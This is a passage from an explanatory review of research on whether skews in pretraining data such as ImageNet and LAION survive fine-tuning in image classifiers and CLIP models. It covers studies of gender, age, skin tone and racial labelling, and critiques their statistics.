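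Putting the square on more of the dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to it. After fine-tuning, sensitivity no longer depended on how common the square had been, and a small fraction of marked pictures was enough for the effect to carry over. If associations involving people behave the same way, a developer cannot predict which ones will survive fine-tuning by auditing ImageNet and ranking them from strong to weak. But the result may not extend to people, because a bright square in a fixed place is much easier to detect than anything about a person. When the team retrained whole networks on one of the new tasks, the ResNet-18 used for their main results was more affected than every other design they tried.

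### Dogs with owners, and older men

The next two tests used ordinary photographs. From COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Salman and colleagues selected pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They pretrained a network to tell the two animals apart, then fine-tuned it on 485 cats and 485 dogs pictured without people. As in the lap-cat example, the network still leaned towards "dog" when a person was present, whether the team had retrained only the last layer or all of them. A comparison network, pretrained on pictures without people, also leaned slightly towards "dog" when a person was present. The team suspects that other objects in those pictures were responsible, so part of the measured sensitivity may have nothing to do with people.

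For the second test, the researchers built a skewed set of 10,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with 4,000 young women, 4,000 older men, and 1,000 each of young men and older women. A network pretrained on these faces to judge "old" or "young" tended to call men old and women young. The researchers then fine-tuned it on another 10,000 faces, half old and half young. The faces were all women's in one version, 80% women's in another, and split equally between the sexes in a third. After every version, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on 2,500 faces from each of the four groups, even when the researchers had retrained all its layers.

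The women-only result fits the linear account, since the new pictures could not teach the network that men can be young. The result with equal numbers is more troubling for a developer because the inherited association still affected the output, even though that dataset included 2,500 young men and had no link between gender and age.

### Tennis balls and fences in ImageNet

In both of those tests, the researchers had deliberately strengthened the skew. For unmodified ImageNet, they looked for visual features that the trained network associates with one label and that they could paste onto any picture. A round yellow shape made the network more likely to predict "tennis ball", and a pattern of crossed wires made it more likely to predict "chainlink fence".

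The researchers then fine-tuned the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Although CIFAR-10 has no category for tennis balls or fences, pasting either one onto the test pictures shifted the fine-tuned network's predictions heavily towards particular labels. This happened both when layers were frozen and when the whole network was retrained. A network trained on CIFAR-10 alone was hardly affected. The same happened with a pasted hat, which ImageNet links to "cowboy hat". The ball and the fence also skewed the predictions of networks fine-tuned to classify birds and scenes.

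This is the most direct evidence that a quirk of the real ImageNet can carry over to a model whose fine-tuning data lacks it. It also shows that an association can affect a different label after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network had no "tennis ball" label, so the yellow circle raised the score of some other label. If a network learned from ImageNet's photos of anglers to link men outdoors with "tench", a photo app with no label for fish could still make errors because of that link, and nobody would recognise where they came from. That example is a guess, because the pasted features were large and artificial, and Salman and colleagues did not test any of ImageNet's links between people and objects.

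### Four attributes out of eleven

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They retrained every layer, used a larger network (ResNet-50), and tested learned associations and underrepresentation separately.

To test whether learned associations survive fine-tuning, the researchers pretrained one network to tell men from women in CelebA, so that its features would be as gendered as possible. They pretrained three comparison networks to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 portraits to recognise each of 11 other attributes, and measured the gap between the false positive rates for women and for men. For seven attributes, the gendered network's gap was no larger than the largest gap among the comparison networks. It was larger for the other four, which were earrings,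 brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Two properties of the new task helped to explain which attributes inherited the bias: how strongly the attribute went with gender in the new pictures, and how hard it was to see compared with gender. The researchers measured the second by training a network on portraits in which the attribute and gender always occurred together, then testing it on portraits in which they did not, to see which one it had learned. A network that already detects gender can use it as a substitute for a subtle attribute, such as bags under the eyes, but gains less from doing so when the attribute is obvious, such as eyeglasses. Both effects were statistically significant, but the regression had only 22 data points and the size of each effect is very uncertain.

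The amount of fine-tuning data mattered too. The gendered and comparison networks reached similar gaps with about 512 fine-tuning pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. When data was scarce, a network trained from scratch had smaller gaps than the pretrained ones but was much less accurate.

Fine-tuning on more images does not help if they repeat the association learned in pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky sorted COCO images by how well the objects in them predicted the person's gender, then fine-tuned on the more predictable half. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between the gendered network and the comparison network. The researchers suggest this happened because the data were so skewed that keeping the association was useful.

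### Correcting the new data

Wang and Russakovsky then asked how far a developer would have to change the fine-tuning pictures to reduce the gap. For bags under the eyes, they set up a task in which women made up 20% of the people with the attribute, and used MoCo, a network that other researchers had pretrained without labels. The network wrongly assigned the attribute to men far more often than to women. The table shows what happened when they raised women's share in the 1,024 fine-tuning pictures and left the test pictures unchanged.

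| Women's share of people with eye bags | AUC | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Using new pictures to reach 30% reduced the gap by about two-fifths with no loss of AUC. Reaching 40% almost closed the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Giving more weight to the women with eye bags already in the dataset, to the equivalent of 30%, reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.34, a little over half the reduction achieved with new pictures.

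These figures show that a developer can correct a gap with little effort, but they don't show that the gap came from pretraining. The fine-tuning data was 80% male for this attribute, so even a network with no pretraining could have learned the association from it. Reducing that skew would shrink the gap whatever its source. The source hardly matters to the developer, because the fix is the same, but it does matter when assessing ImageNet's effect on classifiers.

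The gains were smaller on COCO, where the gaps were already small. When the researchers raised women's share of the people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40%, the AUC stayed at 0.84 and the gap fell from 0.024 to 0.002.

### Kinds of picture missing from pretraining

To test sparse representation, Wang and Russakovsky grouped pairs of attributes into single categories, such as blond hair and brown hair into "light hair". For each pair, they pretrained one network on the first attribute and another on the second, then fine-tuned both on 128 pictures in which the two attributes were equally common. Across 12 pairs, the network pretrained on the first attribute had an AUC 0.124 lower on the second attribute than the other network did. With 1,024 fine-tuning pictures, the difference fell to 0.036.

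Another experiment used datasets in which the unseen variety made up only 10% of the positive examples. Raising that share to 30% let the disadvantaged network match the other in 6 of the 12 pairs when it had 128 pictures, and in 8 of 12 when it had 1,024. Developers therefore could not rely on this correction, even with the larger datasets.

A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects in homes around the world. The network had to recognise 15 kinds of object after fine-tuning on 128 pictures, most of them from COCO, whose pictures come largely from richer countries. The score is the percentage of Dollar Street pictures for which the right answer was among the network's top five guesses.

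| Pretraining data | Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10% | 8.4% |
| GeoDE, a geographically varied collection | 10% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | 20% | 21.7% |

The better pretraining data helped, but replacing about 13 COCO pictures with 13 from Dollar Street helped more. The comparison favours fine-tuning, because the GeoDE network did not receive the extra pictures, which would probably have improved it too. All the scores are also too low for a consumer product, with failures about four times out of five. Because returns diminish, a company that already has thousands of varied pictures should expect much less improvement from another 13.

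### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference to frozen layers. This explains much of it, because freezing made the planted square harder to remove, but not all of it. Salman and colleagues also retrained entire networks, and some of the associations persisted.

The amount of fine-tuning data better explains whether pretraining bias survives. In Wang and Russakovsky's tests, pretraining mattered with 128 or 1,024 fine-tuning images and mattered less as the number grew. They also cite Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that retraining only the last layer can help a network overcome a spurious correlation. Kirichenko's team had about 130,000 CelebA portraits for the comparable experiment, so plenty of suitable data may make up for keeping the other layers frozen.

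But fine-tuning on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures did not remove the tennis ball's effect. The linear account suggests that the effect survived because almost nothing in those pictures would have corrected it. Wang and Russakovsky's portraits, by contrast, always included both men and women, with and without the attribute, so each training step could adjust how the network used gender. Whether the new data contains counterexamples therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size.

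None of these explanations fits the result of Salman and colleagues' age test with equal numbers of men and women. They retrained the whole network on 10,000 faces with plenty of counterexamples, and the association still did not disappear. Perhaps, because the task was the same in both stages, the network could already judge age fairly well, partly by using gender, and had little error left to learn from. The learning rate may also matter. Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best one, while Salman and colleagues used a fixed schedule, and a higher rate can overwrite more of what the network learned in pretraining. Neither paper tested these possibilities.

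The results from frozen backbones may be more relevant to a photo app, because Apple also freezes its shared backbone. But Apple trained that backbone on its own data and has published nothing about which associations it contains.

### Newer networks and partial retraining

The networks in both papers are of an older type, the convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighbouring patches. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. Developers often adapt these large models by a compromise between freezing and full retraining. In low-rank adaptation, the best-known method, they keep each pretrained table of weights $W$ fixed and train two thin tables whose product is added to it:

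$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns and the thin tables have a width of 8, training adjusts about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. Changing so few numbers might preserve more of the original bias. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared low-rank adaptation with full retraining on portraits grouped by race and found no consistent pattern overall. With a basic vision transformer, low-rank adaptation was less accurate than full retraining at estimating age for Black people, the worst-served group. The difference vanished with a stronger transformer. They did not vary the pretraining data, so the result is more about the adaptation method than about whether a model inherits a particular skew.

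Shortages in pretraining data seem to survive fine-tuning when most weights stay fixed. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) adapted three versions of CLIP, each pretrained on a different collection, to recognise scenes. The accuracy of any two versions on a given category differed by 10 to 12 percentage points on average before adaptation and by 3 to 4 afterwards. Adjusting the training penalty to favour rare categories made up for scarcity in the new data but not in the pretraining data, and categories that were rare in both did worst. The researchers had to infer from the models' behaviour which categories were rare in pretraining. They tested only scene and object categories, but a group of people that is scarce at both stages might fare similarly.

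*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) reports much stronger persistence in an experiment on chest X-rays, but the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest. One component of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet concentrated on text stamped in the corner of the X-ray in 123 of 200 images. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi retrained every layer on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of the 123. However, the text still helped to predict the diagnosis in the new data, so retraining did not discourage the behaviour. When they switched the component off in a separate fine-tuned classifier, 5% of the predictions changed, and those for affected images changed no more often than the rest. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but it is at least as likely that the predictions hardly depended on the text.

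### Vision-language models

When a developer uses a vision-language model as a classifier without fine-tuning it, no later training alters what the model learned from its pretraining data. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that, in this use, bias in the model's vectors carries through to its results. It also cites a comparison of 131 CLIP models in which the choice of pretraining dataset and filtering method predicted bias better than any other factor.

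Further training weakens the connection between a pretrained model's bias and the final system's bias, at least in one common design. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten CLIP models with similar overall accuracy but different levels of bias by gender and skin tone. They froze each one and trained a small connector between it and a frozen language model, so that the combined system could describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then checked whether more biased CLIP models produced more biased systems. Across 28 comparisons, the strongest rank correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant.

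Ramos and colleagues think that the connectors make the models alike because they all have to fit the same language model. The average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training. Their conclusion that pretraining bias becomes largely irrelevant is stronger than their data support. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. A correlation also cannot detect a bias that all ten models share, and models from the same family, as these were, probably share several.

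*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and found similar internal associations with gender in both. These associations changed with the picture and differed from those the language model showed when given only text, so the paper attributes them to the part of the model that processes images. Changing a single colour in a picture, for example to pink, shifted the association as much as changing the occupation shown.

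Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured how quickly further training can remove gender bias. They trained CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs, switching between the original data and a balanced version at different points. The models' overall tendency to favour "man" or "woman" depended on which version they saw last, even if it made up only the final 10% of training. Associations between gender and occupation changed in proportion to the total time spent on balanced data, whether that time came first or last. This suggests that brief fine-tuning would remove little of a learned association. However, both stages of training used the same kind of data and task, so a classifier fine-tuned for a narrow product task might behave differently.

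Fine-tuning can also add bias. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) report in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* that models fine-tuned on larger datasets were more likely to learn associations that the pretrained model lacked.

### Skin tone

Neither Salman and colleagues nor Wang and Russakovsky tested skin tone. Their experiments on people covered gender and age, and their experiments on sparse representation covered hair, other facial attributes and household objects. It is reasonable to extend the broad findings to skin tone, because the same arithmetic applies to any visible feature. But Wang and Russakovsky found that associations transfer more readily when the group is easier to see than the thing the label names, and skin tone is easy to see. Their average figures could therefore understate how much bias about skin tone transfers.

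Seth and Pai (2024), in *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, came closest to a direct test. They used two collections of skin images, one with more dark-skinned patients, and pretrained each network on one collection before fine-tuning it on the same one or the other. They conclude that the mix of skin tones in pretraining matters most for fairness, but their figures don't consistently support this. Vision transformers fine-tuned on the lighter-skinned collection had more equal results when they were also pretrained on it, and in several other comparisons the error bars are wider than the differences. They measured fairness by how often a network assigned a diagnosis to each group, which would differ even for a perfect classifier if the groups had different diseases. The two collections also differ in the kind of photograph and the conditions shown, so the results can't be attributed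 to skin tone alone.

Two later studies kept a pretrained skin model frozen and trained only a simple classifier on its output. *DermFM* (2025) used a Google model and found that the classifiers missed more disease in people with Fitzpatrick types 4 to 6. Reweighting and resampling the new data reduced the gap but did not close it. *DermFM* attributes the gap to the pretrained features, though a shortage of dark-skinned patients in the new data could leave the same gap even after reweighting.

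*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) compared four frozen models on pictures with similar diagnoses across skin tones. Accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups, but a model fine-tuned on skin cancer did worst on the lightest skin and a general-purpose one did worst on the darkest. Each of the three groups had only 55 to 77 test pictures, so chance alone would produce a sizeable gap between the highest and lowest scores. Unfamiliar diseases reduced accuracy more. The cancer model's accuracy fell from 0.62 on familiar conditions to 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes and infections, where the general-purpose model scored 0.31 without any training in dermatology. Kunwor and colleagues infer that narrow fine-tuning had removed features needed to classify the new diseases. An error on a dark-skinned user's rash may therefore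 result from missing diseases in the training data, even when missing skin tones appear to be the cause.

None of these studies pretrained two otherwise identical networks on images with different shares of dark-skinned people, fine-tuned both on the same varied images, and compared their errors by skin tone. It is therefore unknown how much ImageNet's shortage of dark-skinned people contributes to errors in a carefully fine-tuned product.

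## Tests of trained models for associations present in their data

Most of the transfer experiments used skews that researchers had planted or deliberately strengthened. To test what a finished model has learned from its own training set, researchers run pictures of different groups through it and check whether the differences in its output match the associations in the data. This requires no training, so they can test large models that few universities could afford to build. But they usually have no second copy of the model, trained on different data, to compare it with, so a match is weaker evidence that the data caused the differences than a controlled experiment would provide.

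### Basketball in ImageNet

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, studied ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They looked for the pictures that the network labelled most and least firmly. To do this they altered each picture in steps too small for a person to notice, each time moving every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the training penalty $\ell$:

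$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x_t,y)\big).$$

Some pictures lose their correct label after one such step. Stock and Cisse use the term "prototypes" for those that keep it after ten. They sorted the basketball pictures this way and looked at who was in them.

| Pictures labelled "basketball" | With at least one Black person | With at least one white person |
|---|---|---|
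| Training set | 53% | about 55% |
| Label survives ten steps | 78% | 44% |
| Label lost after one step | about 20% | 90% |

Black and white people appear about equally often in the training pictures, but the network's classifications are much firmer for pictures with Black people in them. The sample was small. Stock and Cisse do not give the size of the subset they inspected by hand, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category. The percentages would fit nine firm examples (7 with a Black person and 4 with a white person) and ten weak ones, or multiples of those numbers. With nine and ten pictures, chance alone would produce a contrast this strong in this direction about one time in 50.

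The firm examples may also differ from the weak ones in other ways. When Stock and Cisse traced which parts of one picture supported the label, the player's jersey and skin ranked above the ball. If the firm examples were mostly professional games, with printed jerseys and a clear view of the court, the players' skin colour could be incidental. To check, they found pairs of similar photographs on the web that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The network labelled every picture in these pairs that showed a Black person as "basketball" and gave the others different labels. They present the pairs as illustrations and give no count.

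Stock and Cisse say the cause is unclear, but they hypothesize that Black people, though no more common than white people under "basketball", are rarer under the other labels. The Bayes rule from the theory section shows how this would work. Nobody has measured how often Black people appear in the rest of the 1,000-category set, so this example assumes that they appear in 10% of its other pictures of people. The presence of a Black person then multiplies the odds of "basketball" by 0.53/0.10 = 5.3, and their absence multiplies the odds by 0.47/0.90 = 0.52. If the rest of the picture leaves the odds even, the probability of "basketball" is 84% with a Black person in the picture and 34% without one. If the assumed share is 30% instead, the probabilities are 64% and 40%. For any share below 53%, the presence of a Black person makes "basketball" more likely.

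An auditor who counted only the basketball pictures would have found nothing wrong. The hypothesis also implies that removing Black players from those pictures is a poor remedy, because it would make Black people even rarer in the dataset as a whole.

The network seems to have learned other cues besides skin colour this way. It very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", and often labelled pictures of a blue sky with street lamps as "traffic light".

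### Models that never saw a label

Such links may come from the labels that people attach to pictures, such as "basketball". *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) tested two models that learned from ImageNet's pictures without labels. iGPT learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it. SimCLRv2 learned to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same picture, for example one cropped and one blurred.

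With no labels to compare, they measured how close the models' vectors for different pictures were. Their image embedding association test adapts a test from psychology in which people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories, and faster sorting indicates a stronger association. It needs pictures of two groups, such as men ($X$) and women ($Y$), and pictures of two themes, such as careers ($A$) and family ($B$). Each picture $w$ of a person gets a score for how much closer it is to the first theme than to the second:

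$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}.$$

Steed and Caliskan judged significance by regrouping the people in every possible way and counting how often a regrouping gave a larger difference than the real grouping. The table shows five of their 15 tests. A positive number means the first group is closer to the first theme.

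| Groups and themes | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects; pleasant or unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men or women; career or family | 40 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| White or Black people; tools or weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Light or dark skin; pleasant or unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| European or African Americans; pleasant or unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |

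In 8 of the 15 tests, at least one model showed the same association that people do. Steed and Caliskan counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, a lenient threshold. Still, 13 of the 30 results met it, and chance alone would account for about three.

The results on race are less stable. The last row of the table leans towards African Americans, though not significantly. When Steed and Caliskan used a different set of 40 pictures per group, iGPT placed white people closer to the pleasant pictures, with an effect of 1.16. Six photographs are too few to represent a group, and a positive result strictly applies only to the pictures used. Many of those came from Google Image Search. If searches for "husband" and "office" both return pictures of suits, the test may be detecting the suits. Steed and Caliskan chose plain backgrounds where they could, which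 reduces this problem but does not remove the effect of clothes.

The effect size is also a poor guide to the labels a model assigns. If the men's scores average 0.05, the women's average −0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.05, then $d$ is 1.2. If every score were a tenth as large, $d$ would still be 1.2. A large $d$ means the model separates the groups consistently, but the gap may be too small to change any tag in a photo app. There is evidence that the gap does affect search in vision-language models. Across 114 analyses of three models, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in the vectors and bias in the search results. These models search by comparing the same vectors, which probably explains some of the correlation. The correlation was less robust for underrepresented groups.

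Steed and Caliskan infer the source of the associations from other researchers' audits, such as one of Open Images in which women appeared at home more often than men did. They did not count who appears with what in ImageNet. Their design does rule out the labels as the source. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) makes the same point, that the choice of classes cannot explain a bias in a model that never used them. Researchers still use the test, and *I-CARE* (2026) applies it to image generators to see how making a model "unlearn" something changes its other associations.

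### Crime and animal labels in CLIP

Researchers can test vision-language models more directly by supplying offensive labels and counting how often the model picks them. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) describe such a test, run at OpenAI on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of cropped faces in seven racial groups. CLIP had to choose among 21 labels. Fourteen named a race and a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table gives the percentage of each group's faces that received a non-human or crime-related label.

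| Group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label 2.6 times as often as white faces. Google Photos made the same kind of error. The result is consistent with the calculation in the theory section, in which few people in the data have the colouring that many of the animals have. It does not confirm the calculation, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data and nobody outside the company can count the pictures.

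White faces have the highest rate in the crime column, contrary to the stereotype. The list of labels is a likely reason for this. The model gives a face a crime label only if that label matches better than all the others, including the one for the person's own race and gender. Captions seldom mention that somebody is white, so "white man" may be a weak match even for a white man's face, and "suspicious person" can score higher. "East Asian woman" may match the faces of East Asian women so closely that no crime label scores higher. If so, the rates in this column depend as much on how well the correct label fits as on any link the model makes between a group and crime.

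Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the list of possible labels matters by adding "child" to it. With the original list, people under 20 received the most crime-related and non-human labels. Adding "child" cut the share of 10- to 19-year-olds who got either kind from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties hardly changed (13.9% to 13.4%). The model was the same in both runs, but the original list had no good label for a teenager's face, so in some cases the model chose a bad one.

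A later audit is consistent with this finding. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested a CLIP model of the same design on FairFace with different lists of labels. The model assigned non-human labels to 0% of the faces after rounding, compared with 4.9% in the OpenAI test.

The minimum score a label needs to be shown also affects which associations appear. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. At a threshold of 4%, the leading labels for both sexes were words such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A photo app with a sensible threshold would not show those tags, but the associations are still in the model and could determine the label for a picture in which no better label scores well.

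### The dispute over larger datasets

CLIP's training data is private, so researchers could not compare the model with the images it learned from. OpenCLIP, a public project, offers similar models trained on LAION-400M and on its successor, LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs. Researchers can therefore test how more data of the same sort affects racial labelling. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that it made the labelling worse. The average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces rose from 0.22 with the smaller dataset to 0.65 with the larger one.

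In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 14 models. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset. The people pictured had stated their own race and gender, and all posed in the same grey T-shirt with a neutral expression. The labels were the seven offensive ones from the OpenAI test plus "human being".

The effect of more data depended on the size of the model. In the largest model, ViT-L-14, the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men when the dataset grew. In the smaller models, it fell by 20% and 47%, respectively. The Mozilla Foundation's announcement, *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024), says that larger datasets make the "criminal" label more likely for Black and Latino people, but this is true only of the largest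 model.

There are reasons to be careful even about that half of the result. The 14 models are saved versions of five designs, some apparently one pass apart in the same training run. Only three designs came with both dataset sizes, and only one of those was large, so the finding that dataset scale harms large models comes from a single pair of models. Their file names suggest that they also differ in amount of training, since the one trained on LAION-2B processed about 32 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats, and the other about 13 billion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the number of passes or the batch size, and that a different choice of labels, wording or model could easily reverse the results.

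The scores are sensitive because the test multiplies each cosine by 100 before turning it into a probability. This is normal for CLIP, but it means an advantage of 0.01 in cosine multiplies a label's odds by 2.7. A shift of about 0.02 is enough to move one picture's probability from 0.22 to 0.65. The label "human being" also tends to score low, since hardly anyone captions a portrait that way. A plain frontal portrait of an unsmiling person looks somewhat like a police booking photograph, which may explain why ViT-L-14 labelled even the white faces "criminal" 61% of the time.

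None of these objections explains the gap between groups within a model, because the portraits were all of the same kind and the eight labels were the same for everyone. Black and Latino people had the highest "criminal" scores in every model tested, regardless of its training data. This finding is better supported than the one about scale in the paper's title.

Al Sahili and colleagues made the comparison on FairFace and on a second collection of images showing people in everyday scenes. On FairFace, crime labels were rare and did not become more common when the training dataset was larger. The share of faces given these labels fell from 6% to 5% for the small model and stayed at 3% for the large one. To measure inequality, the researchers calculated the relative gap between two groups' rates, so that 12% against 8% counts as 0.5, and averaged it over all pairs of races.

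| Average racial gap in crime labels | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Small design, FairFace | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Small design, everyday scenes | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Large design, FairFace | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| Large design, everyday scenes | 2.18 | 4.64 |

They write that every measure got worse with more data, but several improved in their own results, including the first row here. The gap did widen for the large design on both collections, which agrees with Birhane and colleagues. However, both teams probably tested the same two ViT-L-14 models, so the second study is stronger evidence about those models than about datasets in general. A relative gap is also unstable when the label is rare. If 3% of faces get a crime label, that is about 45 faces in a group of roughly 1,500, and a few dozen pictures can change the ratio severalfold.

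Other work suggests that some associations do grow with the size of the dataset. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more closely its judgments about faces followed the pattern of people's first impressions. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), the comparison of 131 CLIP models mentioned earlier, covered 26 training datasets and found that the choice of dataset was the best predictor of bias. Neither of the LAION audits can separate the effect of more images from that of different images, because they had only two sizes of LAION to compare.

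### Crime words in LAION-400M

Counts of how often words and groups of people appear together in OpenCLIP's training data help interpret the audits of the model. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for 63 crime-related words and looked at who appeared in the matching pictures, excluding those where race or gender was unclear or mixed. They compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

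| Group | Change from expected share |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Men's share was 57% higher than expected. The ratio of actual to expected share was 1.51 for Black people and 0.78 for white people. By Bayes' rule, a crime word is therefore about 1.9 times as likely to accompany a picture of a Black person as an otherwise identical picture of a white person, and 3.9 times as likely to accompany one of a Middle Eastern person.

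When a caption contains a crime word, the person pictured may be a criminal, a victim, a judge or an actor, and the word may describe someone else in the frame. A network trained on the pairs cannot easily distinguish these cases, so the count is a fair measure of what it was exposed to. The race labels are less certain. Random errors would reduce the measured difference between groups, but errors that depend on the setting could create one. For example, if the labelling model tended to mark men with rifles in dry landscapes as Middle Eastern, those errors would account for part of the 206%.

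This count can be compared with the portrait test because some of the models tested were trained on this dataset. For ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues report that "criminal" reached 66% for Black faces, 52% for Latino, 37% for white and 24% for Asian. Among these four groups, the crime-word pairings ranked Black people first and Latino people second, with white and East Asian people tied. The two orders agree, but with only four groups and one tie, they would do so by chance one time in 12. The Chicago portraits have no Middle Eastern category, so the test doesn't cover the group with by far the strongest pairing.

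### Predicting a model's associations from its data

Four groups are too few for a convincing comparison, but a comparison across words can use thousands of data points. Girrbach and colleagues took lists of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M. To measure the skew in the data, they found the captions containing each word, selected the pictures showing only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

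To measure the skew in a CLIP model, they calculated the cosine between the word's vector and the vector of each picture in a set of men and women. Write $m_F$ for the average cosine over the women's pictures, $m_M$ for the average over the men's, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation over all of them. The word's skew in the model is then

$$d(c)=\frac{m_F-m_M}{\sigma}.$$

This is close to the test that Steed and Caliskan used, but with a word in place of the themed pictures. Girrbach and colleagues then fitted a straight line to predict the model's skew from the data's. On the main list of 2,261 words, the line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's skew between words ($R^2$ of 0.57 to 0.71), depending on which pictures of men and women they used. The fit was best with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models.

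They repeated the exercise with two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related data, counting the women in 100 pictures that each version produced for every word. The fit was almost the same, with $R^2$ values of 0.64 and 0.63. A simple count of who appears with each word can therefore predict roughly 60 to 70% of the differences in gender bias between words. The fit was poorer for a second list, which Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues had compiled to audit CLIP in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that its more general words, such as adjectives, often describe things other than people.

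Fitting a curve instead of a line added only one to three points. Some of the remainder may come from indirect pairings, which a count of direct pairings does not include. If "matron" seldom appears with a picture of a person but often appears in the same captions as "nurse", a model could transfer the gender skew of "nurse" to "matron".

The same analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few words occurred often enough with people who are not white. The race result would matter most for errors on darker skin, but a rough calculation shows why it is hard to get. Suppose a word has 100 usable pictures, and 7% of them are expected to show Black people. By chance alone, the count will typically be off by about 2.6 pictures, or 36% of the expected seven. For a gender expected in 45% of the pictures, the typical error is five pictures, or 11% of the expected 45. With that much noise in the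 race counts, even a model that had learned every racial association in its data exactly would appear to match the data only weakly.

The failure to find a relationship for race is not evidence that CLIP learned nothing about race, because the shortage that the dataset audits found also prevents the measurement. A photo company could not safely assume that the 60 to 70% figure for gender also applies to race. A model that has seen seven examples of a pairing may learn it erratically or fill the gap from indirect pairings, and a count would then predict its behaviour less well than it does for gender.

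### Why a match does not establish the cause

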